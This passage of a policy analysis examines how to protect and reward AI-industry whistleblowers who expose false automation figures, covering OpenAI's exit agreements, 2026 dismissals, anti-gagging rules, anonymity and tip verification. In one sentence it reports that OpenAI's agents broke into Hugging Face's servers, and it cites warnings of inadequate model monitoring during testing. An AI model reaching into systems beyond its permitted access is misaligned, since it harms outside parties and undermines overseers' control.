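An analyst who exposed a false ratio under such a statute might receive $9 million or more, but probably not for years, and could be fired the same week. A larger award could make up for that risk, or the law could reduce what the analyst loses by reporting. Protection from retaliation works even where sanctions are small, and it doesn't depend on the regulator winning the case.

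### What an AI researcher stands to lose

The largest financial loss a whistleblower faces is usually equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported pay figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. At those rates, four years of grants would be worth between $1 million and $1.3 million, before any rise in the share price. An engineer who leaves early normally loses any unvested equity. Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because staff can generally do so only when the company organises a sale.

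Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an engineer who has fallen out with one has few comparable employers left. Interviewers there may well know the engineer's former manager.

Many researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B, the most common of these visas, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues point out that dismissal can also undo years of progress towards permanent residence.

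A whistleblower may also fear a lawsuit. Staff sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and the evidence for a good tip is in confidential logs and scripts. US law protects them more than many probably realise. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the immunity does not cover someone reporting a danger that breaks no law, and a company can still sue, leaving the employee to pay for a defence.

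An engineer who reports a false figure may also lose friends at work, because some of them may have compiled the figure or may lose money when the falsehood comes out. A court can order the employer to reinstate the engineer, but it can't do much about colleagues who stop talking to the engineer.

### How often the fears come true

The 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied give a rough idea. They drew on lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, and used interviews, press reports and academic work to collect 58 facts about each case. The cases come from 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, so all of them predate ChatGPT.

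Nearly all of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases the sources did not settle. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

Beri and Baker also looked for what had made people hesitate to report, and found social pressure in at least 14 cases, fear of retaliation in 13 and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 12. A law against retaliation addresses the fear of retaliation and perhaps some of the social pressure, but only a regulator that visibly follows up on tips can do much about the doubt.

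Only four people, or 13 percent, sought anonymity. All four had it at first, and two later lost it.

That 13 percent is a poor guide to how many whistleblowers want anonymity, because people who stay anonymous seldom end up on lists of famous whistleblowers. About a quarter of the SEC's award winners in fiscal 2021 had filed anonymously. The sample also leaves out the people a reward programme most needs to persuade, those who considered the risks and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who knew and did not report, but what they found was too limited to publish.

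Fame could bias the retaliation figure upward, because a dramatic dismissal makes a better story, or downward, because publicity may restrain an employer. The relators whom Dey and colleagues tracked were mostly not famous, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation, so fame alone probably does not explain the high rate. The 57 percent figure is still imprecise, because in a sample of 30 chance could move it by about 18 points either way.

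### OpenAI's exit agreements

The AI industry has had its own cases since 2024, most of the public ones at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting there, announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. The next month he disclosed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that he believed refusing had cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets put his equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, about what the engineer in the earlier calculations could lose.

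Kelsey Piper of Vox then reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing vested equity. One outside estimate is that more than 500 people may have signed. The secrecy clause explains how the practice stayed hidden from outsiders for years, since everyone who knew the terms had either signed or was about to be asked to.

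OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested equity, released most of them from the non-disparagement terms and removed those terms from its standard exit agreement. Kokotajlo apparently kept his shares, but only because he had been ready to lose them and the press took an interest. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

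Kokotajlo was one of 13 people who signed a June 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn". The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee. Such a hotline can help with an honest mistake, but an analyst whose executives ordered a false figure would be reporting it to the people responsible.

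### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Five senators then sent OpenAI questions, as Whistleblower Network News reports in *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*. *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, notes that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from reprisal and asks whether OpenAI did the same.

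Nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action on the complaint. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns and said it had long had one. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that the promise may not be legally binding.

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, checked whether each company had stated that its agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero. The scores are based on published policies, which companies may not follow in practice.

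### The dismissals and resignations of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it would be hard for anyone to prove the real reason for her dismissal.

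A public resignation gets attention, but it is a poor way to keep a check on quarterly figures because the person loses access to the records. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left voluntarily by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

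In the most disputed case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying its investigation had confirmed violations of its policies. After the three published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI said the dismissal was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

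The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by critics of the company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied punishing anyone for speaking out.

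*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. It also reports that the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A developer with that recent experience has reason to worry about leaks.

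On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast.

The public record does not show who is right about the three dismissals, but the dismissals can still influence an engineer who is deciding whether to send a tip. OpenAI decided afterward which conversations with outsiders were part of the job and which were misconduct, and a careful employee would respond by talking to outsiders less. A reporting law could reduce that uncertainty by listing the documents an insider may always give the regulator, such as the logs, script and drafts behind a reported figure.

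### Shares as a reason for silence

Equity discourages reporting even when the employer never finds out who made the report. Suppose a developer's 1,000 staff each hold $2 million in shares, and news of a false report lowers its valuation by 5 percent. The whistleblower loses $100,000, and the other 999 lose almost $100 million between them. Laws against retaliation would not compensate the whistleblower for this loss, so the award has to cover it. The colleagues get no award, which is one reason they may resent the whistleblower.

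Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, can be even more sensitive to the share price. An employee who uses an option to buy a $100 share for $90 gains $10. If the share price first falls by 5 percent, the gain is only $5.

Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found, in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, that companies accused of misreporting granted ordinary employees more stock options in the years they allegedly misreported than in the surrounding years, and more than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

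Managers may have granted the options to keep staff quiet, but a company with an inflated share price also has an ordinary reason to pay people in options, and the study cannot show what managers intended. It also covers only misreporting that eventually came to light. The result is still worrying for AI, where companies normally pay staff generously in equity. Because this is normal, a regulator could learn nothing from the fact that an analyst owns shares, but could learn something from a special grant made in the week the analyst objected to a figure.

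A developer that wanted people to believe its figures could pay the few employees who compile them mostly in cash rather than shares. That would remove the share price's influence on them, but they would still risk losing a very good salary.

### The SEC's rule against gagging staff

Securities law already deals with agreements like the ones OpenAI used. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

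The SEC can penalize a company for such an agreement without finding anyone it silenced. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no witness who had kept quiet as a result. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million for requiring some departing staff to declare, before they could receive deferred pay, that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. This arrangement was similar to OpenAI's. The same month, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up any whistleblower award. Monolith was privately held, so the rule also applies to AI developers that have never listed their shares.

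These penalties are small for a large company, but the rule's main benefit is probably that lawyers now write whistleblower exceptions into standard contracts. Its main weakness for automation reports is that it protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations. An engineer who wanted to tell a different regulator about an understated figure in a confidential filing would need similar protection under another law.

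### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues propose such a rule as one of several amendments to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Senate bill that would protect AI whistleblowers but not pay them. They wrote for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, and both organizations want the bill to pass. The table shows the amendments most relevant to the risks described so far.

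| Problem | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost equity | Double back pay, with no mention of equity | Back pay expressly includes equity |
| Visas | No specific protection | Permission to work and stay for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending |
| Proving the employer's motive | Employee shows that reporting contributed to the harm | Retaliation presumed within 90 days of a report, unless the employer disproves it |
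| Outside evaluators | Not covered | Anyone with access to a developer's systems under a written agreement |
| Confidentiality agreements | Unenforceable against a protected report | Also illegal to use them to discourage one |
| Fines for retaliation | None | Up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, or $10,000 for an individual |

The equity amendment could double what an engineer recovers. Suppose an engineer on $557,000 a year, half of it equity, spends a year out of work. Double back pay comes to $557,000 if a court counts only salary, and $1.11 million if it also counts the shares. US courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, and Gitau and colleagues argue that this uncertainty affects senior staff most, because they have the most equity and often the best evidence. Settling the question in the statute would cost the government nothing.

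Under the visa amendment, protection would start once an employee had made a credible showing of retaliation, because a visa can lapse long before anyone rules on a complaint. A related amendment would let a court keep a whistleblower in the job while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, so their equity would also continue to vest.

The presumption of retaliation comes from California law. It would help most in a case like the January dismissal at OpenAI, where the employer and employee give incompatible reasons and the timing suggests retaliation. But an employer can rebut the presumption, or avoid it by waiting until day 91 to retaliate. The proposal would be stronger for quarterly reports if the period ran until some time after the regulator had finished handling the tip.

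The fine could be the most powerful of these changes. At 1 percent of revenue, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would face a $200 million fine for dismissing one analyst in retaliation. The same proposal would allow prison sentences of up to a year for individuals who knowingly retaliate, and up to five years in aggravated cases. Business groups would surely object to penalties of that size for a decision about one employee, and a legislature could get much of the effect with a smaller percentage.

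Even with every amendment, the bill might not have protected the three OpenAI researchers. It covers reports to supervisors, government agencies and Congress. The amendments would extend protection to evaluators' staff and to some public disclosures, but they do not clearly protect a developer's employee who confides in an evaluator. Since evaluators may do much of the checking that governments rely on, a statute could treat regulator-approved evaluators as proper recipients of tips.

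In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

### When only five people know

Anonymity would make much of this protection unnecessary, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. But withholding a name gives little protection when only five people know the fact that was reported. If the developer learns that there was a tip and considers all five equally likely, it has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. The evidence usually improves those odds. A tip that includes the script must have come from someone who could open it, and the system may have recorded who did so recently. The developer will also look first at an employee who objected in a meeting.

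An insider can have a lawyer file the tip, or use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Even with these precautions, the developer may be able to identify the insider if only a few people had the information.

The reporting rules can increase the number of people who could be the source of a tip. If developers must show final figures to the staff who supplied the data, perhaps 40 people would know both the reported ratio and the logged one. The chance of guessing the source at random would then fall from 20 percent to 2.5 percent. The regulator can also require every developer to file its scripts and daily totals routinely. A whistleblower would then only have to tell the regulator which line to read, without copying anything.

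Award announcements need similar care. The SEC removes names from its award orders, but this works better for an agency that oversees thousands of companies than for one that oversees five AI developers. If a regulator made one award every few years, even the date might identify the case. It could publish totals covering several years instead of individual orders.

### Acting less predictably on tips

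A regulator can also expose an informant by acting on a tip. If inspectors visit only after tips, a visit proves that somebody talked. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a wrongdoer threatens the one person who could report him. He can see whether the authorities intervene but not whether that person reported, so he threatens to retaliate if they intervene. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend that the authorities respond less predictably, sometimes intervening when nobody has reported anything, so that an intervention no longer proves that someone did.

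Suppose a developer implies to an analyst that they will lose their job and $2 million of equity if the regulator inspects this quarter. If the regulator inspects after every tip and never otherwise, an analyst who reports loses $2 million that they would have kept by staying silent. If the regulator also inspects 30 percent of the time without a tip, the analyst already has a 30 percent chance of losing the equity while staying silent. Reporting then raises that chance by only 70 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of $1.4 million.

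The threat also becomes harder for the developer to sustain. To keep it credible, the developer would have to dismiss a loyal analyst after every random inspection, about once a year, and would soon have trouble finding analysts.

The regulator can make an inspection even weaker evidence of a tip by waiting before it acts on some tips. The table assumes five developers that each file four reports a year. The last column gives the number of inspections in a year with no tips.

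| Inspected after a tip | Inspected without a tip | Extra expected loss from reporting | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 percent | $2 million | 0 |
| 100 percent | 30 percent | $1.4 million | 6 |
| 80 percent | 30 percent | $1 million | 6 |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | $600,000 | 10 |

If a programme pays awards, ignoring tips usually leaves whistleblowers worse off. Moving from the second row to the third saves the analyst $400,000 in expected losses but cuts the chance of an award by a fifth. If the expected award was $15 million, that cut costs the analyst $3 million. The analyst gains overall only if the expected award was below $2 million. A programme with large awards should therefore add random inspections and still follow up every good tip, perhaps after an unpredictable delay. A programme with token awards, or none, has more reason to let some tips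 wait.

Random inspections hide a source only if inspections prompted by a tip look the same. If inspectors go straight to the subagent filter, they reveal to the developer what the tip was about. They would need a standard list of requests that always includes the filter, and would have to spend time on reports they have no reason to doubt. Six such inspections a year is not much work by the standards of financial regulation, though each would need people who can read cluster logs.

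A field experiment by Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues supports the general idea. They surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as "yes" regardless of the worker's answer, so nobody could be sure that a recorded "yes" was a real accusation. The researchers knew how many answers the survey had altered, so they could still estimate the true rate. Reports of physical and sexual harassment roughly quadrupled, from below 2 percent of workers. A regulator could not pay an award or impose a sanction based on such an answer, but it could use the method to decide which developer to inspect.

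### Reports that wait for a match

Another way to protect the first person to report is to pass on their allegation only if someone else makes a matching one. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposed that people deposit allegations with a trusted intermediary that would do this. Callisto, a non-profit, built such a system for victims of sexual assault at American universities. The first person no longer has to make the accusation alone, and the recipient gets accusations that support each other.

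An escrow especially suits automation reports because the evidence is split between employees. The engineer saw the dashboard and the policy writer saw the report, and neither may realise that the other is worried. An escrow that matched deposits about the same figure would combine their evidence. The date of each deposit could set its priority for an award, so that nobody lost a claim by waiting for a match.

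The drawback of an escrow that needs two deposits is that it doesn't send a lone witness's report to the regulator. If each person has a 3 percent chance of sending a tip directly, the chance of at least one tip from a team of five is 14 percent. For the escrow to match that, each person's chance of making a deposit would have to be about 14 percent. In a team of 30, it would have to be only 6.6 percent to match the chance of at least one direct tip. Escrows therefore work best in larger teams, where anonymity was already fairly safe. In small teams, depositors should be able to choose a date on which their report goes to the regulator even without a match.

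A suspicious manager could also deposit a fake allegation to find out whether a real one was waiting. The intermediary should therefore send matched reports only to the regulator and never tell depositors about a match. The manager could then infer a match only from an inspection, which would be weak evidence if the regulator also inspects at random.

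## Testing tips and discouraging false ones

Besides protecting its informants, a regulator has to check whether they are right. In the invented case, the analyst sends in logs showing 4 agent-workdays for every human workday, while the developer reported 2. The analyst is honest but has made two mistakes, and a careless investigator could drop the case over either one.

### From tip to finding

A screener decides whether the tip would describe a violation if it were true, and whether it contains anything the regulator can check. The screener must know the reporting rules and be able to recognise a cluster log. If a tipster writes only "the automation numbers are fake", the tip will go no further unless the screener writes back to ask which numbers, so a true tip can fail at this stage because it is badly written.

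An engineer then recalculates the ratio using the official definition. The analyst's 32,000 agent-hours a day come from the last week of the quarter, but the rules require the quarterly average, which is 29,600. The rules also exclude the time agents spend waiting for experiments to finish, about 4,000 hours a day. That leaves 25,600 agent-hours against 8,000 human hours, a ratio of 3.2. The analyst's ratio of 4 was too high, but the engineer would have been wrong to close the case after finding the first mistake. The developer's reported ratio of 2 still looks false, and 3.2 is above the level at which the developer's safety policy requires new precautions.

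The regulator must make sure documents will be preserved before asking for them. Detailed logs take up a lot of space, so a company may routinely delete them after a few weeks. But a developer that receives a preservation request will realize somebody has talked, unless the regulator routinely sends every developer the same request. The request should be written by a lawyer and an engineer who knows which systems hold the data. If they leave out the script's edit history, the regulator may end up with the numbers but no evidence of who changed them.

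The regulator can limit its demand for documents to the daily totals, the script with its edit history, and the drafts of the report. A demand for "all records concerning automation" would give the developer's lawyers grounds to object for months and bring in trade secrets the regulator doesn't need. The developer can usually withhold drafts that contain legal advice, and these may include the most revealing ones. In this case, the edit history shows that someone added a filter nine days before the filing. The filter removes subagents, which the rules require developers to count, and cuts the total from 25,600 agent-hours to 16,000.

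Interviews should establish who asked for the filter and why. The investigator has to be able to follow technical answers, because the developer's own team will be able to. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, recommends having AI expertise on any team that looks into a complaint. Interviews fail when the witnesses have already agreed on an account, and questions that are too well informed can expose the analyst. Asking everyone who handled the figure the same questions makes exposure less likely.

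The developer then replies. Debevoise points out that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the wider context, which the developer can supply in its reply. For example, it might prove that it asked the regulator in the spring whether subagents count and never got an answer. Whoever judges that reply must be senior enough to admit that the regulator was at fault. A developer can also send 300 pages of technical argument that nobody at the regulator has time to test.

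Finally, the regulator has to decide whether the figure was false and whether the developer knew it was. A message asking the analyst to get the ratio under 3 would be strong evidence of both. Without it, the regulator might conclude that the developer misread the rule, order a correction and impose no sanction. The government would then have the true figure, but a programme that pays only a share of sanctions would pay the analyst nothing.

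### What wrong findings do to honest developers

The regulator can also mistakenly sanction a developer whose figure was right. Beri and Baker argue that how often false tips succeed matters more for compliance than how many are filed, because agencies already discard tens of thousands of useless tips a year. A developer has an incentive to report honestly only if the gain from lying is less than the sanction multiplied by the difference between a liar's chance of being sanctioned and an honest developer's.

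The table takes a lie worth $50 million and a 60 percent chance that the regulator catches and sanctions a liar.

| Chance of sanctioning an honest developer | Sanction needed to deter the lie | Honest developer's expected loss per report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $83 million | $0 |
| 10 percent | $100 million | $10 million |
| 20 percent | $125 million | $25 million |
| 30 percent | $167 million | $50 million |
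| 50 percent | $500 million | $250 million |

A regulator that makes more mistakes therefore needs larger sanctions, which do more harm to honest developers who are sanctioned by mistake. At 60 percent, no sanction is large enough, because honest and lying developers face the same risk of being sanctioned.

Honest reports probably outnumber false ones, which makes the problem worse. If five developers file 20 reports a year and two of them are false, error rates like those in the third row would produce an average of 1.2 deserved and 3.6 undeserved sanctions a year. Three out of four sanctions would punish a developer for an honest report, and other developers would soon stop seeing a sanction as evidence that a report was false.

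A stricter test can deter more lies even if it lets some liars go. If a second engineer repeats every calculation, for example, that might spare three-quarters of the honest developers who would otherwise be sanctioned but also cause a tenth of the valid cases to fail. A liar's risk of sanction would fall from 60 to 54 percent, and an honest developer's from 20 to 5 percent. The gap would grow from 40 to 49 percentage points, so the sanction needed to deter lying would fall from $125 million to $102 million. Whistleblowers with true tips would win slightly less often, so awards would have to rise by about a ninth to be worth the same to them.

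### Protection can attract weak claims

Even without an award, an employee who is about to be fired for poor work might send a meritless tip to gain legal protection from dismissal. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), a working paper revised for publication in 2020, uses a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment to compare two kinds of protection. One is easy to obtain because it depends on what the employee believed, and the other is stricter because it depends on facts.

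The easily obtained protection produced more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Stricter protection reduced both problems. In another version of the paper, Mechtenberg and colleagues conclude that meritless claims hamper the improvement in deterrence expected from protection.

False tips are a real difficulty for the proposal to presume retaliation whenever a dismissal follows within 90 days of a tip, since a struggling employee could send one to obtain the presumption. But strict requirements for protection would exclude an engineer who has seen a 4 on a dashboard and cannot open the script. A law could protect anyone with a reasonable belief that the developer's report is false, and reserve awards and the quickest investigations for people who can identify a record that contradicts it. A regulator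 that can recalculate a ratio in an afternoon should also be harder to discourage than a prosecutor who has only an employee's word.

### Lawyers as the first filter

The SEC received an average of 49 tips every workday in 2021, according to Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). Beri and Baker cite critics who say that only 30 to 50 people review them. Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom of information requests to find out which tips succeed at the SEC and at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets and runs a similar programme. People with lawyers appeared to do significantly better than people without. Lawyers who had brought tips before did better than newcomers, and former SEC lawyers did better than almost anyone.

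Platt concludes that the agencies have in effect privatised the sorting of tips. This saves them work because lawyers filter out weak tips, as they do weak qui tam suits, and organise the evidence before an agency sees it. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A fresh look at whistleblower rewards*, consider this screening an important and neglected reason for the American programmes' success. They put the lawyers' usual fee at around 30 percent of the award.

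Clients of a single law firm received nearly two-thirds of the money the CFTC had awarded, according to the University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022). Lawyers who are former officials may succeed because they choose better cases and know what investigators need, or because their old colleagues read their tips more carefully. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the agencies withhold information, citing whistleblowers' anonymity. In a summary of his research, Platt asks whether well-connected lawyers have captured the programme.

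An AI regulator would get lawyers' help only if the awards were large. A 30 percent fee on a $27 million award is $8.1 million, enough to pay for experts who can read cluster logs. California's current maximum penalty would limit an award to $300,000 and the fee to $90,000, and few lawyers would take the risk for that amount. But there are so few developers that the regulator could probably read every tip itself and give employees without lawyers the same attention as those with them. It could also publish the share of award money that goes to each law firm's clients over several years, and temporarily bar its former staff from representing whistleblowers.

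### Grudges, short sellers and delay

Some informants want to hurt their employer. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases in which tips succeeded and found signs of a grudge in at least 10. A grudge is therefore a poor reason to reject a tip that the records support.

Courts rarely find that a whistleblower sued out of malice. JD Supra's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* counts 15,964 qui tam suits between fiscal 1987 and 2023. Defendants in 121 of them asked for legal fees, arguing that the suit was mainly harassment, and courts agreed in 43, about 0.3 percent of all suits. This count excludes malicious suits that ended before anyone asked for fees, and it is little help in estimating the much larger number of sincere but weak suits.

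Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so they can make money from an accusation as soon as it becomes public, whether or not the regulator upholds it. *The Short Seller Enrichment Commission*, an episode of the podcast inSecurities, discusses Platt's research on activist short sellers in the SEC's programme. Platt thinks their involvement may undermine the programme's aims. Confidential automation reports would give short sellers little basis for an accusation, but an employee could tell them about a tip. The AI whistleblower programme could ask informants to declare any bets against the developer, and could refuse awards to people who traded on the accusation.

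Delay is harder to prevent. An analyst with no rival for the award could let a violation grow before reporting it, and a daily penalty would make waiting more tempting. With a penalty of $1 million a day and a 30 percent share, each day of delay could add $300,000 to the analyst's award.

The law could remove most of the temptation to delay a tip by basing the award on only part of the developer's penalty. The developer would pay for every day the false figure stood, but the award would count at most 30 of the days between the analyst's discovery and the tip, which leaves time to find a lawyer. An analyst who waited 200 days would earn no more than one who waited 30, and could earn less if the programme also cut awards for unreasonable delay.

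### Bypassing the company

Internal reporting channels do not always work, though companies complain that awards draw employees away from them. Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe Wells Fargo, the US bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had received 700 whistleblower complaints about the gaming of its sales incentives. According to its federal regulator, it missed several chances to act from 2010 on, and the fraud became widely known only in 2016.

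A programme's rules can still make the problem better or worse. Under the Justice Department's 2024 pilot programme, a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets certain other conditions, can expect prosecutors not to charge it. Whistleblowers can earn an award only for misconduct the department does not already know about. The law firm Debevoise expects this to make employees more likely to go to the department without telling their company, since an internal warning gives the company a chance to report first. The SEC removes much of this incentive by treating a tip as if it had arrived on the date of the employee's internal report.

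### Secrets in the evidence

Developers will also object that tips could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. The worry is reasonable, because daily totals of agent-hours reveal something about a developer's computing power, and a script may name internal systems. But an employee can submit a tip about a ratio without copying model weights, training methods or the content of any experiment, none of which the regulator needs.

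A tip form could ask where a record is instead of asking for the record itself, for instance by requesting the name of the script and the date of the edit. Investigators could read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and take away only their own calculations. This would leave the evidence with the company under investigation, so the regulator would also need a way to detect tampering. Developers could send it a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code computed from their contents. The hash reveals practically nothing about the logs, but it would no longer match them if anyone edited them later.

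### The British regulators' case against awards

In autumn 2013 two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), visited American agencies to study their award programmes. The FCA also lent the SEC a member of staff. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), the regulators' note to a parliamentary committee, advised against copying the programmes. The table pairs some of its objections with the replies in Nyreröd and Spagnolo's review, and adds how each might apply to automation reports.

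| Objection in 2014 | Reply in 2021 | For automation reports |
|---|---|---|
| Money attracts malicious and speculative tips | Little evidence of fabrication; lying to a court is a crime | Logs can expose many false tips quickly |
| People may entrap others into wrongdoing | US courts can cut the award of someone who planned the fraud | Edit histories help to show who changed a figure |
| Courts may distrust a witness who stands to gain | In a cartel, pay the first informant and have an unpaid one testify | Records can supply much of the proof |
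| Awards undermine internal reporting | 83 percent of SEC whistleblowers reported internally first | Depends on how the rules treat internal warnings |
| Programmes are complex and costly | An average SEC tip costs about $2,263 to process and brings in about $60,498 in sanctions | Fewer tips, but each needs engineers |

Nyreröd and Spagnolo call their cost figures very rough. The figures also leave out deterrence, which would be the main benefit of a programme for automation reports.

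The regulators' central claim was that no empirical evidence linked awards to more or better tips. This was unsurprising, because the SEC had paid only a handful of awards when they wrote. Nyreröd recalls that Spagnolo, then his boss, was furious about the seven-page note, which cited no research, and had him work on a response. That response eventually became *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021), in which they complain that even important institutions have made claims that contradict the independent evidence.

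Their review cites several studies from after 2014. One of them, Raleigh (2020), looked at companies that had lobbied against the SEC's programme. After the programme began, executives and other insiders at these companies made less profit from buying their company's shares, relative to insiders elsewhere, which suggests less illegal trading on private information. Some of the newer evidence is weaker. The law firm Ashurst's summary of Lockhart's research, which favours rewards, cites a rise of almost 50 percent in tips in fiscal 2023, but two people sent the SEC enough tips that year to account for its whole increase.

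Fewer than 1 percent of the whistleblowing cases the regulators handled led to a fine, because most useful tips led supervisors to correct a problem instead. An award based on a share of fines would have paid almost none of these whistleblowers, which strengthens the case for a guaranteed payment. Even without awards, the number of cases the FCA recorded rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013.

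Britain has since changed direction. Its tax authority introduced a stronger reward scheme in 2025. *A sign of things to come* (Clifford Chance, 2025) describes payments under the previous scheme as discretionary and typically small. On 12 October 2026 the UK government opened a consultation, which closes on 8 January 2027, on letting the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime, pay informants wherever they live. Lawyers are divided: *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) quotes one who called the scheme "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a paid informant's motives, while *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) reports that some white-collar crime specialists welcomed it.

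### Rules for handling tips

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British consultation covers whether knowingly false reports should be a crime, as an independent review had recommended. A programme for automation reports also needs a penalty for such reports, but a fine alone would not be enough. If an invented tip has a 5 percent chance of winning $27 million, it is worth $1.35 million on average. If the regulator had an even chance of proving that the tip was invented, deterring it would take a fine above $2.7 million, which few engineers could pay. Better checking that cut the tip's chance of success to 0.5 percent would reduce the necessary fine to $270,000. The penalty should apply only to people who knew their tip was false. Threatening engineers who make honest mistakes, such as overlooking the rule on waiting time, would silence others who were right.

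Deadlines should fit the reporting cycle. The regulator could screen a tip within five working days, recalculate the figure within 30 days and issue a provisional finding within 80, before the next quarterly report is due. If the regulator missed a deadline, it would have to explain the delay to the whistleblower, but the case would continue so that a developer couldn't get it dropped by replying slowly.

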